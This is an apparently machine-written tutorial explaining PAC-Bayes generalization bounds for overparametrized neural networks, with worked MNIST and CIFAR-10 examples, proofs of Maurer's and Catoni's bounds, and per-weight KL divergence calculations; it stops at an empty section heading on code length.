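# PAC-Bayes Bounds and the Generalization of Overparametrized Neural Networks

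## Why is it surprising that a network with zero training error predicts well?

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training sets the weights by reducing the network's errors on a collection of examples, such as labeled images. Generalization is the trained network's success on examples outside that collection, and a generalization bound is a theorem that puts an upper limit on its error rate there. PAC-Bayes bounds differ from older ones by limiting the average error rate over a probability distribution on networks. In 2017, they gave the first upper limits below 100% for trained networks with far more weights than training examples. Many researchers took this as at least part of the explanation, missing from older theory, for why such networks predict well.

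### Risk, empirical risk and the gap between them

*Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification* (Langford, 2005) uses weather forecasting as a running example. The input is a day's air pressure and cloud cover, the label is "rain" or "no rain", and the data are m = 100 past days. If it rained on 38 of those days, a predictor that always outputs "no rain" has an empirical risk (its average error on the training examples, also called training error) of 0.38. Its risk is its expected error on a new day from the same source, which nobody can observe directly. The generalization gap is the risk minus the empirical risk. If the risk were 0.5, the gap would be 0.12.

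The theorems below need one assumption about the data, that the examples come independently from a single unknown distribution. Langford calls this the only unverifiable assumption in the setup. Weather on consecutive days violates it because wet weather tends to last, but well-separated days come reasonably close to satisfying it.

If we replace the lazy predictor with a network that has 1,000 weights, the model is overparametrized, meaning it has more adjustable weights than training examples. Such a model can typically match all 100 outcomes, flukes included, which makes its empirical risk zero. But the risk would have been zero for almost any weather, so it seems to carry no information about tomorrow. Conventional wisdom in statistics was that such a model has overfitted and will predict badly.

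Large networks regularly predict well anyway. Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, trained networks on 55,000 images from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, to separate the digits 0–4 from 5–9. One network had a single hidden layer of 600 units and about 471,000 weights, more than eight per image. It made errors on 0.1% of the training images and 1.8% of 10,000 test images. A network with 2.4 million weights reached zero training error and 1.5% test error. *On the Generalization Mystery in Deep Learning* (2022) traces the puzzle back to work from 1996.

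### Guarantees for every predictor at once

Suppose someone fixes a predictor before seeing any data. Each training example is then like a toss of a biased coin that lands on "error" with probability equal to the risk. The chance that the empirical risk falls short of the risk by ε or more is at most e^(−2mε²). For m = 55,000 training examples and ε = 0.01, that is about 1 in 60,000, so the training error of such a predictor would be an excellent estimate of its risk.

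Training breaks the premise because it picks the predictor after looking at the data. Seldin (2025), in *Machine Learning*, compares this to choosing an archer for a competition by letting each candidate shoot once. If enough of them are poor archers, one will probably hit the bull's eye by luck and be chosen over a good one. The trial shots correspond to predictions on the training data, and the winner's shot is an overly optimistic measure of the winner's skill.

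The standard remedy is uniform convergence, a guarantee that holds for every predictor in a class at the same time. Whichever member training picks, and however it picks, the guarantee covers it. For a finite class H the proof is short. Add up the chances of a misleading result over all the members, which gives at most |H|·e^(−2mε²). Set this total equal to δ, the failure probability one is willing to accept, and solve for ε. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training examples, every predictor in H satisfies

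generalization gap ≤ √( (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)) / (2m) ).

The network with 471,000 weights belongs to a finite class H, because a computer stores each weight in a fixed number of bits. At 32 bits per weight, the network takes about 15.07 million bits, so H has 2 to the power of 15.07 million members. Multiplying the exponent by ln 2 gives ln|H| ≈ 10.4 million. The other term, ln(1/δ), is about 3 for δ = 0.05, which is negligible. Dividing by 2m = 110,000 gives about 95, and the square root is about 9.7. The theorem therefore guarantees that the network errs on at most about 970% of new images. Such a bound is called vacuous, because it is no better than the trivial statement that the error rate is at most 100%.

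The bound on the gap is also far from useful. It drops below 1 only with more than 5.2 million training images, and below 0.1 only with more than 520 million. With 55,000 images, it guarantees a gap of at most 0.1 only for a class with about 50 weights or fewer.

The crude counting may be to blame. Many settings of the weights compute nearly the same function, and Seldin notes that similar predictors tend to have misleadingly low training error on the same samples. The richness of a class therefore matters more than the number of its members. Learning theory has two classical measures of richness.

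A class of two-way classifiers shatters a set of points if, for every possible labeling of those points, some member of the class produces it. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. With m training examples, uniform convergence limits the gap between training error and true error to something of order √(d/m). *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues, 2017) shows that for networks of ReLU units, which output max(0, x), with W weights in L layers, the largest possible VC dimension is of order W·L·log W in all practical cases, which is more than the number of weights. For the 471,000-weight MNIST network, Dziugaite and Roy computed an upper limit of 26 million on the VC dimension, and √(26 million / 55,000) is about 22, although the gap can never exceed 1. They estimate that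 even 72 units in the first hidden layer are too many for a useful bound, since 72 units that each read 784 pixels together have 56,448 weights, more than there are training images.

Rademacher complexity measures how rich a class of predictors is on the training inputs. Each input gets a random label of +1 or −1 from a fair coin toss, and the predictor in the class that agrees best with these labels is scored by the average of label times prediction. The Rademacher complexity is the average of this score over many random labelings. It is near 0 for a class that cannot fit random labels and equals 1 for a class that can match every labeling. The gap is at most this number plus a small term that shrinks as m grows. Nobody can compute the best match exactly for a class of large networks, but we can train a network on random labels and measure how well it fits them.

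### Networks fit random labels

Zhang, Bengio and colleagues ran that experiment in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016). They used CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes, with 50,000 images for training and 10,000 for testing. They replaced every training label with a random one and trained standard networks with the same settings as for the real labels. They used stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which adjusts the weights in small steps using a few examples at a time. The networks included small versions of Inception and AlexNet, which are convolutional networks designed for images, and two fully connected networks. The table gives the error rates, in percent, of networks trained without data augmentation or weight decay (a penalty on large weights).

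| Network | Weights | Real labels: training error | Real labels: test error | Random labels: training error | Random labels: test error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1,649,402 | 0.00 | 14.25 | 0.00 | 90.22 |
| Small AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 0.00 | 23.93 | 0.18 | 90.14 |
| Fully connected, 3 hidden layers | 1,735,178 | 0.00 | 47.61 | 0.00 | 89.52 |
| Fully connected, 1 hidden layer | 1,209,866 | 0.00 | 49.49 | 0.66 | 89.39 |

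Guessing among ten classes gives 90% error, so the networks trained on random labels learned nothing that carried over to the test set, even though they fit the training set perfectly or nearly so. With real labels, all four networks have zero training error, but their test errors range from 14% to 49%, so training error cannot even be used to rank them by how well they predict.

Zhang and colleagues found the same result in other settings. On ImageNet, with about 1.28 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 4.8% training error on random labels, and its test error of 99.89% was again no better than chance. Networks also fitted images of random noise. Fitting random labels took only a small constant factor longer than fitting real ones. When Zhang and colleagues corrupted only a fraction of the CIFAR-10 labels, training error stayed at zero and test error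 climbed steadily toward 90% as the fraction grew.

Regularization, meaning any device that discourages complicated solutions, was the usual explanation for why big models don't overfit. It helped in these experiments, but too little to explain why the networks generalized. Weight decay and random image cropping lowered the small Inception network's test error on real labels from 14.25% to 10.95%, a modest gain for a network that already generalized without them. On ImageNet, the larger network still fitted more than 90% of the random labels when trained with weight decay and dropout, which randomly switches off units during training. However, AlexNet with weight decay failed to fit random labels on CIFAR-10.

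Zhang and colleagues also proved that a network with two layers of weights, m hidden units and 2m + d weights in total can reproduce any labels on any m distinct inputs with d coordinates each. The construction maps each input to a different number, sorts the inputs by that number, and sets one hidden unit's threshold just below each. The first input then activates one unit, the second activates two, and so on, so the output weights can be solved for one at a time, each fitting one more label. For the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images, cropped as in the experiments to 28 by 28 pixels in three colors, this takes 102,352 weights, less than a tenth of what the networks in the table have.

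### What the experiment rules out

The number of predictors in a class, its VC dimension and its Rademacher complexity do not depend on the true labels, so they are the same whether the network trains on real labels or random ones. A bound on the generalization gap that uses only one of these quantities and m is therefore also the same in both cases. It must be at least 0.90 to hold for the small Inception network trained on random labels, where the gap was 0.90. A sharper proof cannot bring it below 0.90 for real labels, where the gap was 0.14, so these quantities cannot explain why the two gaps differ.

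Uniform stability fails for a related reason. It measures how much the trained predictor changes when one training example changes, in the worst case over all possible data. It therefore depends only on the training algorithm, not on the labels in a particular run.

Training may reach only a small part of the class, perhaps the networks with small weights, in which case one should measure the richness of that part. Researchers had proved Rademacher bounds of this kind, which depend on the size of the weights instead of their number, and many believed that these explained generalization at least qualitatively. Dziugaite and Roy evaluated the best available ones on networks trained by stochastic gradient descent and found them vacuous, though they noted that better bounds under similar hypotheses might still exist.

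Bansal, Kaplun and Barak (2020), in *Understanding generalization requires rethinking deep learning?*, summarize the finding by saying that training performance could reveal "nothing at all" about test performance. This is true of training error alone, but some other property of the trained network, one that differs between real and random labels, could still explain why the network predicts well.

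In 2021, Zhang, Bengio and colleagues republished their paper as *Understanding Deep Learning (Still) Requires Rethinking Generalization* and proposed an explicit test for any measure meant to explain generalization. The test computes the measure on a network trained with natural data and on one trained with randomized data. If the two values agree, the measure fails. Passing shows much less, because many quantities differ between the two networks without explaining generalization. The paper also surveys four years of responses, including PAC-Bayes bounds, and concludes that a full mathematical account is still out of reach.

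Others think the puzzle was overstated. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, agrees that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity do not explain the behavior of large networks, but argues that understanding it never required rethinking generalization. In Wilson's view, PAC-Bayes and related bounds already had the right form, because they depend on which predictors are likely beforehand and do not penalize a model merely for being able to fit noise. The two sides disagree less about the experiments than about whether these bounds explain them.

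### Certifying a network without a theory of it

The test-set bound is an easy way to get a strong guarantee for a trained network. It is an upper limit on risk computed from the network's errors on examples held out of training. The network does not depend on these examples, so the coin-toss argument applies without any correction for selection. If the network makes k errors on m held-out examples, the bound is the largest error rate at which k or fewer errors would still have probability at least δ. A looser closed-form version is k/m + √(ln(1/δ)/(2m)), which is the finite-class bound for a class with one member, since ln 1 = 0.

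In the rain example, with 38 errors on 100 held-out days, Langford applies the method in both directions with δ = 0.1 and gets a range of 0.30 to 0.47 for the risk. The method becomes very precise with more data. For the MNIST networks and their 10,000 test images, Dziugaite and Roy found upper limits only about half a percentage point above the observed test errors. The upper limit on the risk was about 2.3% for the network whose finite-class bound was 970%. *Generalization in Deep Learning* (2017) likewise derives numerically tight guarantees for deep networks from validation data.

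The bound requires choosing the network before seeing the held-out examples. If someone trains 1,000 networks and keeps the one with the best test score, that score may be partly luck, and the finite-class formula with |H| = 1,000 applies. The bound loosens only a little in this case. With 10,000 test examples and δ = 0.05, the margin in the closed-form version grows from 1.2 to 2.2 percentage points.

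The test-set bound even passes the randomization test, since it would come out near 50% for an MNIST network trained on random labels. But it depends on the network only through its error count, so it would be identical for a lookup table with the same count and can't explain why the errors are few. It also requires holding out examples that could be used for training. Langford points out that for some learning problems, training on those examples would have reduced the risk from 0.5 to 0.

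## What does a PAC-Bayes bound say, and why is it true?

A PAC-Bayes bound limits risk using the training error, so it needs no held-out examples. Like the finite-class bound, it holds however training picks the predictor. It replaces ln|H| with a quantity that depends on what training picked and on a reference point fixed beforehand.

A PAC-Bayes bound starts with a prior P, a probability distribution over predictors. After seeing the training data, one picks a second distribution, the posterior Q, which usually favors predictors with low training error. With high probability, the risk of Q is close to its training error, provided that Q does not differ too much from P. The bound measures this difference by the KL divergence KL(Q‖P) and divides it by m, the number of training examples, so Q can differ more from P when there is more data.

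### The theorem

The theorem concerns a randomized predictor, which draws a new predictor h from Q for each input and returns h's output. If the predictors are neural networks, this is a stochastic network, with fresh weights for each prediction. R(h) is the risk of h, and R̂(h) is its training error. R(Q) and R̂(Q) are their averages over h drawn from Q.

The KL divergence is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over predictors h drawn from Q. For continuous weights, Q(h) and P(h) are probability densities. The divergence is zero if Q equals P and positive otherwise. It is infinite if Q gives positive probability to a set of predictors that has zero probability under P.

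A small version of the same quantity compares two error rates q and p:

kl(q‖p) = q·ln(q/p) + (1 − q)·ln((1 − q)/(1 − p)).

This is the KL divergence between two coin flips that land on "error" with probabilities q and p. It is zero when q = p and grows as p moves away from q.

The standard form of the theorem comes from Maurer (2004), in *A Note on the PAC Bayesian Theorem*. Take m ≥ 8 independent training examples from one distribution, a failure probability δ, and any P that does not depend on the examples. With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the examples, every distribution Q satisfies

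kl( R̂(Q) ‖ R(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

We choose P before drawing the data and Q afterward. The probability 1 − δ refers only to the draw of the data, and when the draw is favorable, the inequality holds for all Q at once. We can therefore search for Q by any method, even trying thousands of candidates on the training data and keeping the one with the lowest bound, without correcting for the number of candidates tried.

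To use the best of 100 priors after seeing the data, one applies the theorem to each with δ/100 in place of δ, which adds ln 100, or about 4.6, to the numerator. One may also obtain a data-dependent prior by fitting P on examples that the bound leaves out.

The words "prior" and "posterior" come from Bayesian statistics, where the prior expresses a belief about which predictor is right and Bayes' rule turns it into the posterior. The theorem doesn't require P to express a belief or Q to come from Bayes' rule. Catoni (2007), in *Pac-Bayesian Supervised Classification*, stresses that calling P a prior means only that it does not depend on the training sample. Q can be any distribution. If P favors bad predictors, the theorem still holds, but the bound will be weak because every Q with low training error will have a large KL divergence from P.

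PAC stands for "probably approximately correct", a framework for guarantees that hold with high probability for any data distribution. In *Some PAC-Bayesian Theorems*, McAllester (1999) aimed to combine this framework with Bayesian inference, so that a learner could use an informed guess about the problem and keep a guarantee that holds even if the guess is wrong.

### Paying for the chosen posterior only

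The finite-class bound is a special case. If P gives every member of a finite class H the same probability, and Q puts all its probability on the one predictor that training picked, then KL(Q‖P) = ln|H|. *User-friendly introduction to PAC-Bayes bounds* (Alquier, 2021) recovers the earlier theorem exactly in this way. For the MNIST network with 471,000 weights, the KL divergence would still be 10.4 million nats, which is far too large for a useful bound.

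There are two ways to tighten the bound. First, P need not be uniform. The penalty for picking a single predictor h is ln(1/P(h)), which is small when P(h) is large. But P can't give every predictor a high probability, since its probabilities sum to 1. Alquier points out that the larger the class, the more thinly this total must be spread.

The second way is to spread Q out. Suppose P is uniform over the class and Q is uniform over half of it. Then Q(h)/P(h) is 2 for every predictor h that Q can draw, so the KL divergence is ln 2, about 0.69 nats, whether the class has a thousand members or 2 to the power of 15 million. More generally, if Q is P restricted to a set A of predictors, the KL divergence is ln(1/P(A)), which depends only on the share of P that falls in A.

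This share can be tiny. A KL divergence of 5,000 nats corresponds to a set with a prior probability of about 10^(−2171), which is still large enough for a useful bound when m = 55,000.

Catoni uses this to compare the KL divergence with the VC dimension. Let A contain every setting of the weights that classifies all the training examples as the trained predictor does. Then this Q has the same training error as the trained predictor. If the class has VC dimension d, no larger than m, there are at most (em/d)^d such sets, so for the set with the largest share of P, the KL divergence is at most d·ln(em/d) nats. This is roughly the complexity term in a VC bound. The KL divergence is smaller than that for a predictor whose set has more than an equal share of P, and can be larger for one whose set has a very small share.

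KL(Q‖P) depends on the Q chosen for each network, so unlike the complexity term of a uniform bound, it can differ between a network that fits real labels and one that fits random labels. The theorem doesn't guarantee that a network with millions of weights has a nearby Q with both low training error and a small KL divergence, so one has to find such a Q.

### The proof

An example with m = 55,000 shows why the bound depends on the KL divergence. Here a predictor is misleading if its training error is at least 0.1 below its risk. By the coin-toss argument, a predictor fixed in advance is misleading with probability at most e^(−1100). Averaged over possible data sets, misleading predictors therefore make up at most e^(−1100) of P. By Markov's inequality, their share is at most 20 times that in at least 95% of data sets. For those data sets, a posterior that contains only misleading predictors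 must have a KL divergence from P of at least 1100 − ln 20, or about 1,097 nats. The full proof covers gaps of every size at once.

Write E_P[…] and E_Q[…] for averages over predictors drawn from P and Q, and E_S[…] for an average over possible training samples. The first ingredient lets us replace an average under Q, which depends on the data, with an average under P. For any function f of the predictor and any Q,

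E_Q[f] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln E_P[e^f].

To prove it, rewrite the average under P as an average under Q by weighting each predictor with P(h)/Q(h). This can only lose the predictors that Q never draws, so

E_P[e^f] ≥ E_Q[ e^f · P(h)/Q(h) ] = E_Q[ exp( f − ln(Q(h)/P(h)) ) ].

By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average. The exponential is convex, so the right-hand side is at least exp( E_Q[f] − KL(Q‖P) ). Taking logarithms gives the result. The result also follows from a formula of Donsker and Varadhan, and *PAC-Bayesian Inequalities for Martingales* (2011) argues that "change of measure inequality" is the better name for it.

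Now choose f(h) = m·kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)), which is large when the training error of h is misleading. We need a limit on the average of e^f. Consider first a single predictor that one fixes before seeing the data. Its number of errors k follows the binomial distribution for m tosses of a coin with error rate R(h). Written out, the exponential is

e^f = (k/m)^k · (1 − k/m)^(m−k) / ( R(h)^k · (1 − R(h))^(m−k) ).

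The denominator cancels against the same factor in the probability of k errors, which removes the unknown risk. This leaves the sum, over k from 0 to m, of the binomial probability of exactly k errors in m independent trials with error rate k/m. Each term is a probability, so it is at most 1, and the sum is at most m + 1. Maurer sharpens this to 2√m for m ≥ 8 by approximating the factorials with Stirling's formula. He also shows that the sum is at least √m, so this line of proof can hardly remove the logarithmic term in the theorem.

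The limit of 2√m holds for every predictor separately, so it also holds for the average over predictors drawn from P:

E_S[ E_P[e^f] ] = E_P[ E_S[e^f] ] ≤ 2√m.

The equality swaps the two averages, and this is where the proof uses the independence of P from the data. If P changed with the sample, we could not average over samples first with the predictor held fixed, and the theorem would be false. For example, someone could train a network to zero error on random labels and set P and Q both equal to that network, which makes the KL divergence zero. With m = 55,000, the formula would then give an error bound of about 0.02% for a network that does no better than guessing.

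Markov's inequality now turns the average into a statement about a single data set. A nonnegative quantity exceeds its average by a factor of more than 1/δ with probability at most δ. Hence, with probability at least 1 − δ,

E_P[e^f] ≤ 2√m/δ.

Q does not appear in this statement. Once it holds for the data set at hand, the change of measure applies to every Q without any further appeal to chance, which is why the theorem covers all posteriors at once. Inserting the limit gives

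m · E_Q[ kl(R̂(h)‖R(h)) ] ≤ KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ).

The left side averages the kl over individual predictors, but the theorem bounds the kl of the averages. Since kl is jointly convex, Jensen's inequality gives kl(R̂(Q)‖R(Q)) ≤ E_Q[kl(R̂(h)‖R(h))]. Dividing by m completes the proof. According to Maurer, Markov's inequality is the loosest step.

### From the theorem to an error rate

Let K be the right-hand side of the theorem's inequality, (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ))/m. The bound on the risk is the largest p for which kl(R̂(Q)‖p) ≤ K. This p has no simple formula in general, but it is easy to compute numerically, and Dziugaite and Roy use Newton's method.

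Many papers use a simpler and weaker formula, which comes from Pinsker's inequality, kl(q‖p) ≥ 2(p − q)². To see why the inequality holds, start at p = q, where both sides are zero, and increase p. The left side grows at the rate (p − q)/(p(1 − p)) and the right side at the rate 4(p − q). Since p(1 − p) is never more than 1/4, the left side always grows at least as fast. Putting Pinsker's inequality into the theorem and solving for the risk gives

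R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ)) / (2m) ).

This is the finite-class bound with KL(Q‖P) in place of ln|H|, plus a small term ln(2√m).

The derivation also shows that the square-root form is weak for predictors that rarely err. The two growth rates agree only at p = 1/2, and at p = 0.05 the left side grows more than five times as fast as the right. Using Pinsker's inequality amounts to assuming that every predictor's error count is as noisy as tosses of a fair coin, but the count varies much less when errors are rare.

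Suppose the training error of Q is zero, KL(Q‖P) = 5,000 nats, m = 55,000 and δ = 0.05. The term ln(2√m/δ) is about 9.1, so K = 5,009.1/55,000 ≈ 0.0911. At zero training error, kl(0‖p) = ln(1/(1 − p)), and the exact form has a closed solution:

R(Q) ≤ 1 − e^(−K) ≈ 8.7%.

The square-root form gives √(K/2) ≈ 21%. To reach 8.7% with it, the KL divergence would have to fall to about 820 nats.

The ratio between the square-root bound and the exact bound grows with more data, because for small K the exact bound is close to K, while the square-root bound shrinks only with the square root of K. With four times as many examples and the same KL divergence, the exact bound is about 2.3% and the square-root bound about 10.7%. The confidence level hardly matters here. At the original sample size, lowering δ from 0.05 to one in a million leaves the exact bound at 8.7%.

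Alquier considers the faster rate at zero training error very important for neural networks, since they usually classify their training data perfectly. But R̂(Q) is zero only if almost every network drawn from Q has zero training error, which is a much stronger condition than the trained network having zero training error.

García-Pérez, Parrado-Hernández and Shawe-Taylor (2025), in *Some theoretical improvements on the tightness of PAC-Bayes risk certificates*, compare several explicit formulas that approximate the exact form, including one of their own, R̂(Q) + K + √(2·R̂(Q)·K). The table shows the values of the three forms for different training errors of Q, with K = 0.0911 as in the example.

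| Training error of Q | Exact form | Square-root form | Formula of García-Pérez and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.7% | 21.3% | 9.1% |
| 2% | 14.2% | 23.3% | 17.1% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 31.3% | 32.6% |
| 30% | 51.1% | 51.3% | 62.5% |

At 30% training error, the square-root form is almost as tight as the exact bound. It has a reputation for looseness because people usually apply it to neural networks with low error rates. The exact bound also rises quickly with a little training error, by 5.5 percentage points between 0% and 2% in the table.

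### Catoni's linear form and the Gibbs posterior

Both forms so far make it awkward to work out which Q gives the lowest bound. Catoni found a version in which the answer has a formula. Fix a number λ > 0 before seeing the data. With probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q) + ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ) )/λ + λ/(8m).

The proof uses the same steps with f(h) = λ·(R(h) − R̂(h)). For a fixed predictor, Hoeffding's inequality, which also gave the e^(−2mε²) in the coin-toss argument, bounds the average of e^f by e^(λ²/(8m)). The last Jensen step is unnecessary because f is already linear in the two error rates.

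λ sets the exchange rate between training error and KL divergence. A large λ makes the KL divergence cheap but increases the last term. The best λ depends on KL(Q‖P), and thus on the data, which the theorem does not allow. Alquier describes the usual remedy, which is to fix a grid of values in advance and divide δ among them. For values of λ up to m, a grid with equal spacing adds about ln m to the numerator, and a grid whose values grow by a constant factor adds only about ln ln m.

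For a fixed λ, the best posterior minimizes R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P)/λ. The change of measure inequality finds it. With f = −λR̂(h), the inequality rearranges to

λ·R̂(Q) + KL(Q‖P) ≥ −ln E_P[ e^(−λR̂(h)) ].

The right side does not depend on Q, so no posterior can go below it. Equality holds for exactly one distribution, the Gibbs posterior:

Q(h) = P(h) · e^(−λR̂(h)) / E_P[ e^(−λR̂(h)) ].

The Gibbs posterior reweights the prior P by a factor that decreases exponentially with each predictor's training error. At λ = 0 it equals P, and as λ grows it concentrates on the predictors with the lowest training error among those to which P gives weight. The name comes from statistical mechanics, where a distribution of this form gives the probability of each state of a system from the state's energy and the system's temperature. Here training error corresponds to energy and λ to inverse temperature.

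The formula also resembles Bayes' rule, which multiplies the prior by the likelihood of the data. *How Good Is PAC-Bayes at Explaining Generalisation?* (Picard-Weibel, Clerico and colleagues, 2025) describes the Gibbs posterior as Bayes' rule with the negative of the risk in place of the log-likelihood. If the loss is the negative log-likelihood and λ = m, the Gibbs posterior is the Bayesian posterior. However, the bound above assumes a loss between 0 and 1, and the negative log-likelihood can fall outside that range.

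They give a small example with two predictors and m = 500. One predictor makes no training errors and the other errs on half of the examples, and P gives each a probability of 1/2. With λ = 100, the Gibbs posterior Q multiplies the bad predictor's weight by e^(−50), so it nearly always uses the good one. The KL divergence is then about ln 2, or 0.69 nats. With δ = 0.05, the bound is 6.2%, the sum of 0 for training error, 0.037 for the KL divergence and confidence, and 0.025 for the last term. If P instead puts all its probability on a third predictor with 10% training error, Q must equal P and the bound is 15.5%. The first prior gives a smaller bound even though its average training error is 25%, because Q can concentrate on the good predictor with a KL divergence of only 0.69 nats.

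Nobody can compute the Gibbs posterior exactly for a neural network, because its denominator is an average over all settings of millions of weights. Instead, researchers usually restrict Q to a simple family, such as normal distributions, and search for the distribution in that family that gives the lowest bound.

The linear form also has a convenient relative that needs no grid. Thiemann, Igel, Wintenberger and Seldin proved that

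R(Q) ≤ R̂(Q)/(1 − λ/2) + K/(λ(1 − λ/2)).

This bound follows from the kl form, so it holds simultaneously for every λ between 0 and 2, and we can choose λ after seeing the data. When the training error is zero, the best choice is λ = 1, which gives a bound of 2K, or 18% in the running example.

### Ten years of refinements

Work on PAC-Bayes bounds began with a 1997 conference paper by John Shawe-Taylor and Robert Williamson, "A PAC analysis of a Bayesian estimator". In *Understanding the Generalization of Deep Neural Networks through PAC-Bayes bounds*, Potapczynski, Lotfi and colleagues credit it with inspiring the first PAC-Bayes bounds, which McAllester proved. In his 1999 bound for general classes, the quantity under the square root is the sum of the KL divergence and ln(1/δ) + (5/2)·ln m + 8, divided by 2m − 1. For the example with zero training error and 5,000 nats, the bound is 21.4%.

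In 2001, Langford and Matthias Seeger replaced the squared difference between the two error rates with the kl. Their version, as Maurer restates it, has ln(2m/δ) in the numerator and m − 1 in the denominator, and it lowers the bound in the example to 8.714%.

Maurer's 2004 version reduces this to 8.705%. He calls his improvement "not spectacular" but significant in terms of the failure probability δ. With 10,000 examples, it lowers a bound's failure probability from 1 in 100 to less than 1 in 10,000.

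Catoni's 2007 monograph gives a sharper bound related to the linear form. For posteriors with zero training error, it has no ln(2√m) term and reduces to R(Q) ≤ 1 − exp(−(KL(Q‖P) + ln(1/δ))/m), whose right-hand side is 8.695% in the example.

All the refinements after 2001 together lower this bound by about 0.02 percentage points. Halving the KL divergence to 2,500 nats would lower the bound to 4.5%.

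## How can the KL term stay small when a network has millions of weights?

A weight adds to the KL divergence only if its distribution under Q differs from its distribution under P. If the training data leave a weight undetermined, Q can give it the same distribution as P, and it adds nothing. The KL divergence can therefore be small even when a network has millions of weights.

### The cost of one weight

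The standard calculation uses normal distributions with independent weights. Under P, a weight has mean w0 and variance λ, which from here on is no longer the parameter in Catoni's bound. Under Q, it has mean w and variance s. The densities of Q and P are then products with one factor per weight, so ln(Q/P) is a sum with one term per weight. For a value x drawn from Q, the term is

½·ln(λ/s) − (x − w)²/(2s) + (x − w0)²/(2λ).

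The average of (x − w)² is s, and the average of (x − w0)² is s + (w − w0)². Each weight therefore adds

½( s/λ − 1 + (w − w0)²/λ − ln(s/λ) )

nats to the KL divergence. This is zero if s = λ and w = w0. Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, give an example of weights that can keep their prior distribution. In a small set of handwritten digits, several pixels are never used, so the weights that read them have no effect on the network's behavior.

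The table shows the KL term for the MNIST network with 471,000 weights when Q keeps every mean at w0 but gives each weight less noise than P does. The last column is the exact bound for m = 55,000 and δ = 0.05, assuming Q has zero training error.

| Standard deviation under Q, as a share of that under P | Nats per weight | Total nats | Bound on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.0104 | 4,880 | 8.5% |
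| 50% | 0.32 | 150,000 | 93% |
| 10% | 1.8 | 851,000 | 100% |
| 1% | 4.1 | 1.9 million | 100% |

If Q narrows a weight's standard deviation to 1% of the prior's and shifts its mean one prior standard deviation away from w0, that weight adds 4.1 + 0.5 = 4.6 nats to the KL term. If all 471,000 weights did this, the total would be about 2.2 million nats, or 39 per training image, and the bound would be vacuous. If only 1,100 weights did and the rest kept their prior distribution, the total would be about 5,070 nats and the bound would be 8.8%. That total is close to the KL divergence that Dziugaite and Roy measured for their network.

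Moving the posterior means away from the prior's means adds the total squared distance divided by 2λ to the KL term, regardless of how many weights share that distance. A larger prior variance λ reduces this contribution but increases the contribution from specifying the weights precisely. For example, if a weight's mean is ten prior standard deviations from w0, the distance adds 50 nats. With a prior ten times as wide, the distance adds only 0.5 nats, but specifying the weight to the same absolute precision adds 2.3 nats more than before.

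Treating the weights as independent can also inflate the KL divergence. Suppose two weights have standard deviation 1 under P and affect the output only through their sum, which must have a standard deviation of at most 0.01 under Q. An independent Q has to give each weight a standard deviation of about 0.007, so the KL divergence is 8.9 nats. A Q with correlated weights can restrict only the sum and let the difference vary as it does under P, which halves the KL divergence. Dziugaite and Roy mention such dependence between weights as one reason why their bound could be tighter.

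### Why Q cannot be a single network

Ordinary training produces one fixed set of weights, which corresponds to s = 0 for every weight. The term −½·ln(s/λ) then makes the KL divergence infinite. Each halving of a weight's standard deviation increases the divergence by as much as ln 2 (0.69 nats), so the divergence grows without limit as the standard deviation approaches zero.

The same follows from the meaning of the KL divergence. A continuous distribution gives zero probability to any single point, just as a random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5. The trained network is one point, so P gives it zero probability.

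Rounding the weights to 32 bits makes the KL divergence finite. With a uniform P, however, it is 10.4 million nats, the same as in the finite-class bound, because every weight adds about 22 nats, including the ones that do not matter.

Adding noise to the weights avoids both problems. Q becomes a distribution over networks around the trained one, and each weight can have as much noise as possible without raising the training error much. However, the guarantee covers the stochastic network, not the trained one.

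### The KL divergence as a volume

If Q is P restricted to a region A, the KL divergence is −ln P(A). Let A be a region of weight settings around the trained network that all have low training error. The KL divergence is then small if a network drawn at random from P has a large enough chance of landing in A. Because the KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of 1/P(A), a chance of 10^(−2000) may be large enough, since it gives a KL divergence of about 4,600.

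Suppose P is uniform over a box, and A is a smaller box inside it. P(A) is the product of the fractions of each weight's range that A covers, and the KL divergence is the sum of ln(1/fraction) over all the weights. A weight restricted to 1% of its range adds ln 100, about 4.6 nats, and an unrestricted weight adds nothing.

When a network has many weights, small differences in width produce enormous differences in volume. Fan, Sandlund and Ko (2025) note in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* that a region twice as wide in each of N directions has 2^N times the volume. For 471,000 weights, the log volume differs by 326,000 nats.

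Scherlis and Belrose estimated such volumes for trained networks. They moved in random directions from the trained weights until the network's outputs changed by more than a small threshold, then converted the distances into the probability that random initialization would pick weights inside that boundary. For Pythia 31M, a small language model with 31 million weights, the probability was about 1 in 10^(360,000,000). This corresponds to a KL divergence of about 830 million nats, or 27 per weight.

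That is probably far more than a PAC-Bayes bound would need. The method usually underestimates the volume because random directions tend to miss the few in which the region is widest. The region also contains only networks that give nearly the same outputs as the trained one, while a bound only requires low training error.

The estimates are more informative as comparisons between networks. Scherlis and Belrose trained two copies of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights on CIFAR-10. They trained one normally and "poisoned" the other by also training it to perform poorly on a separate set of images. Both copies fitted the training data, but the poisoned one generalized worse and had the smaller volume.

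### The KL divergence as a code length

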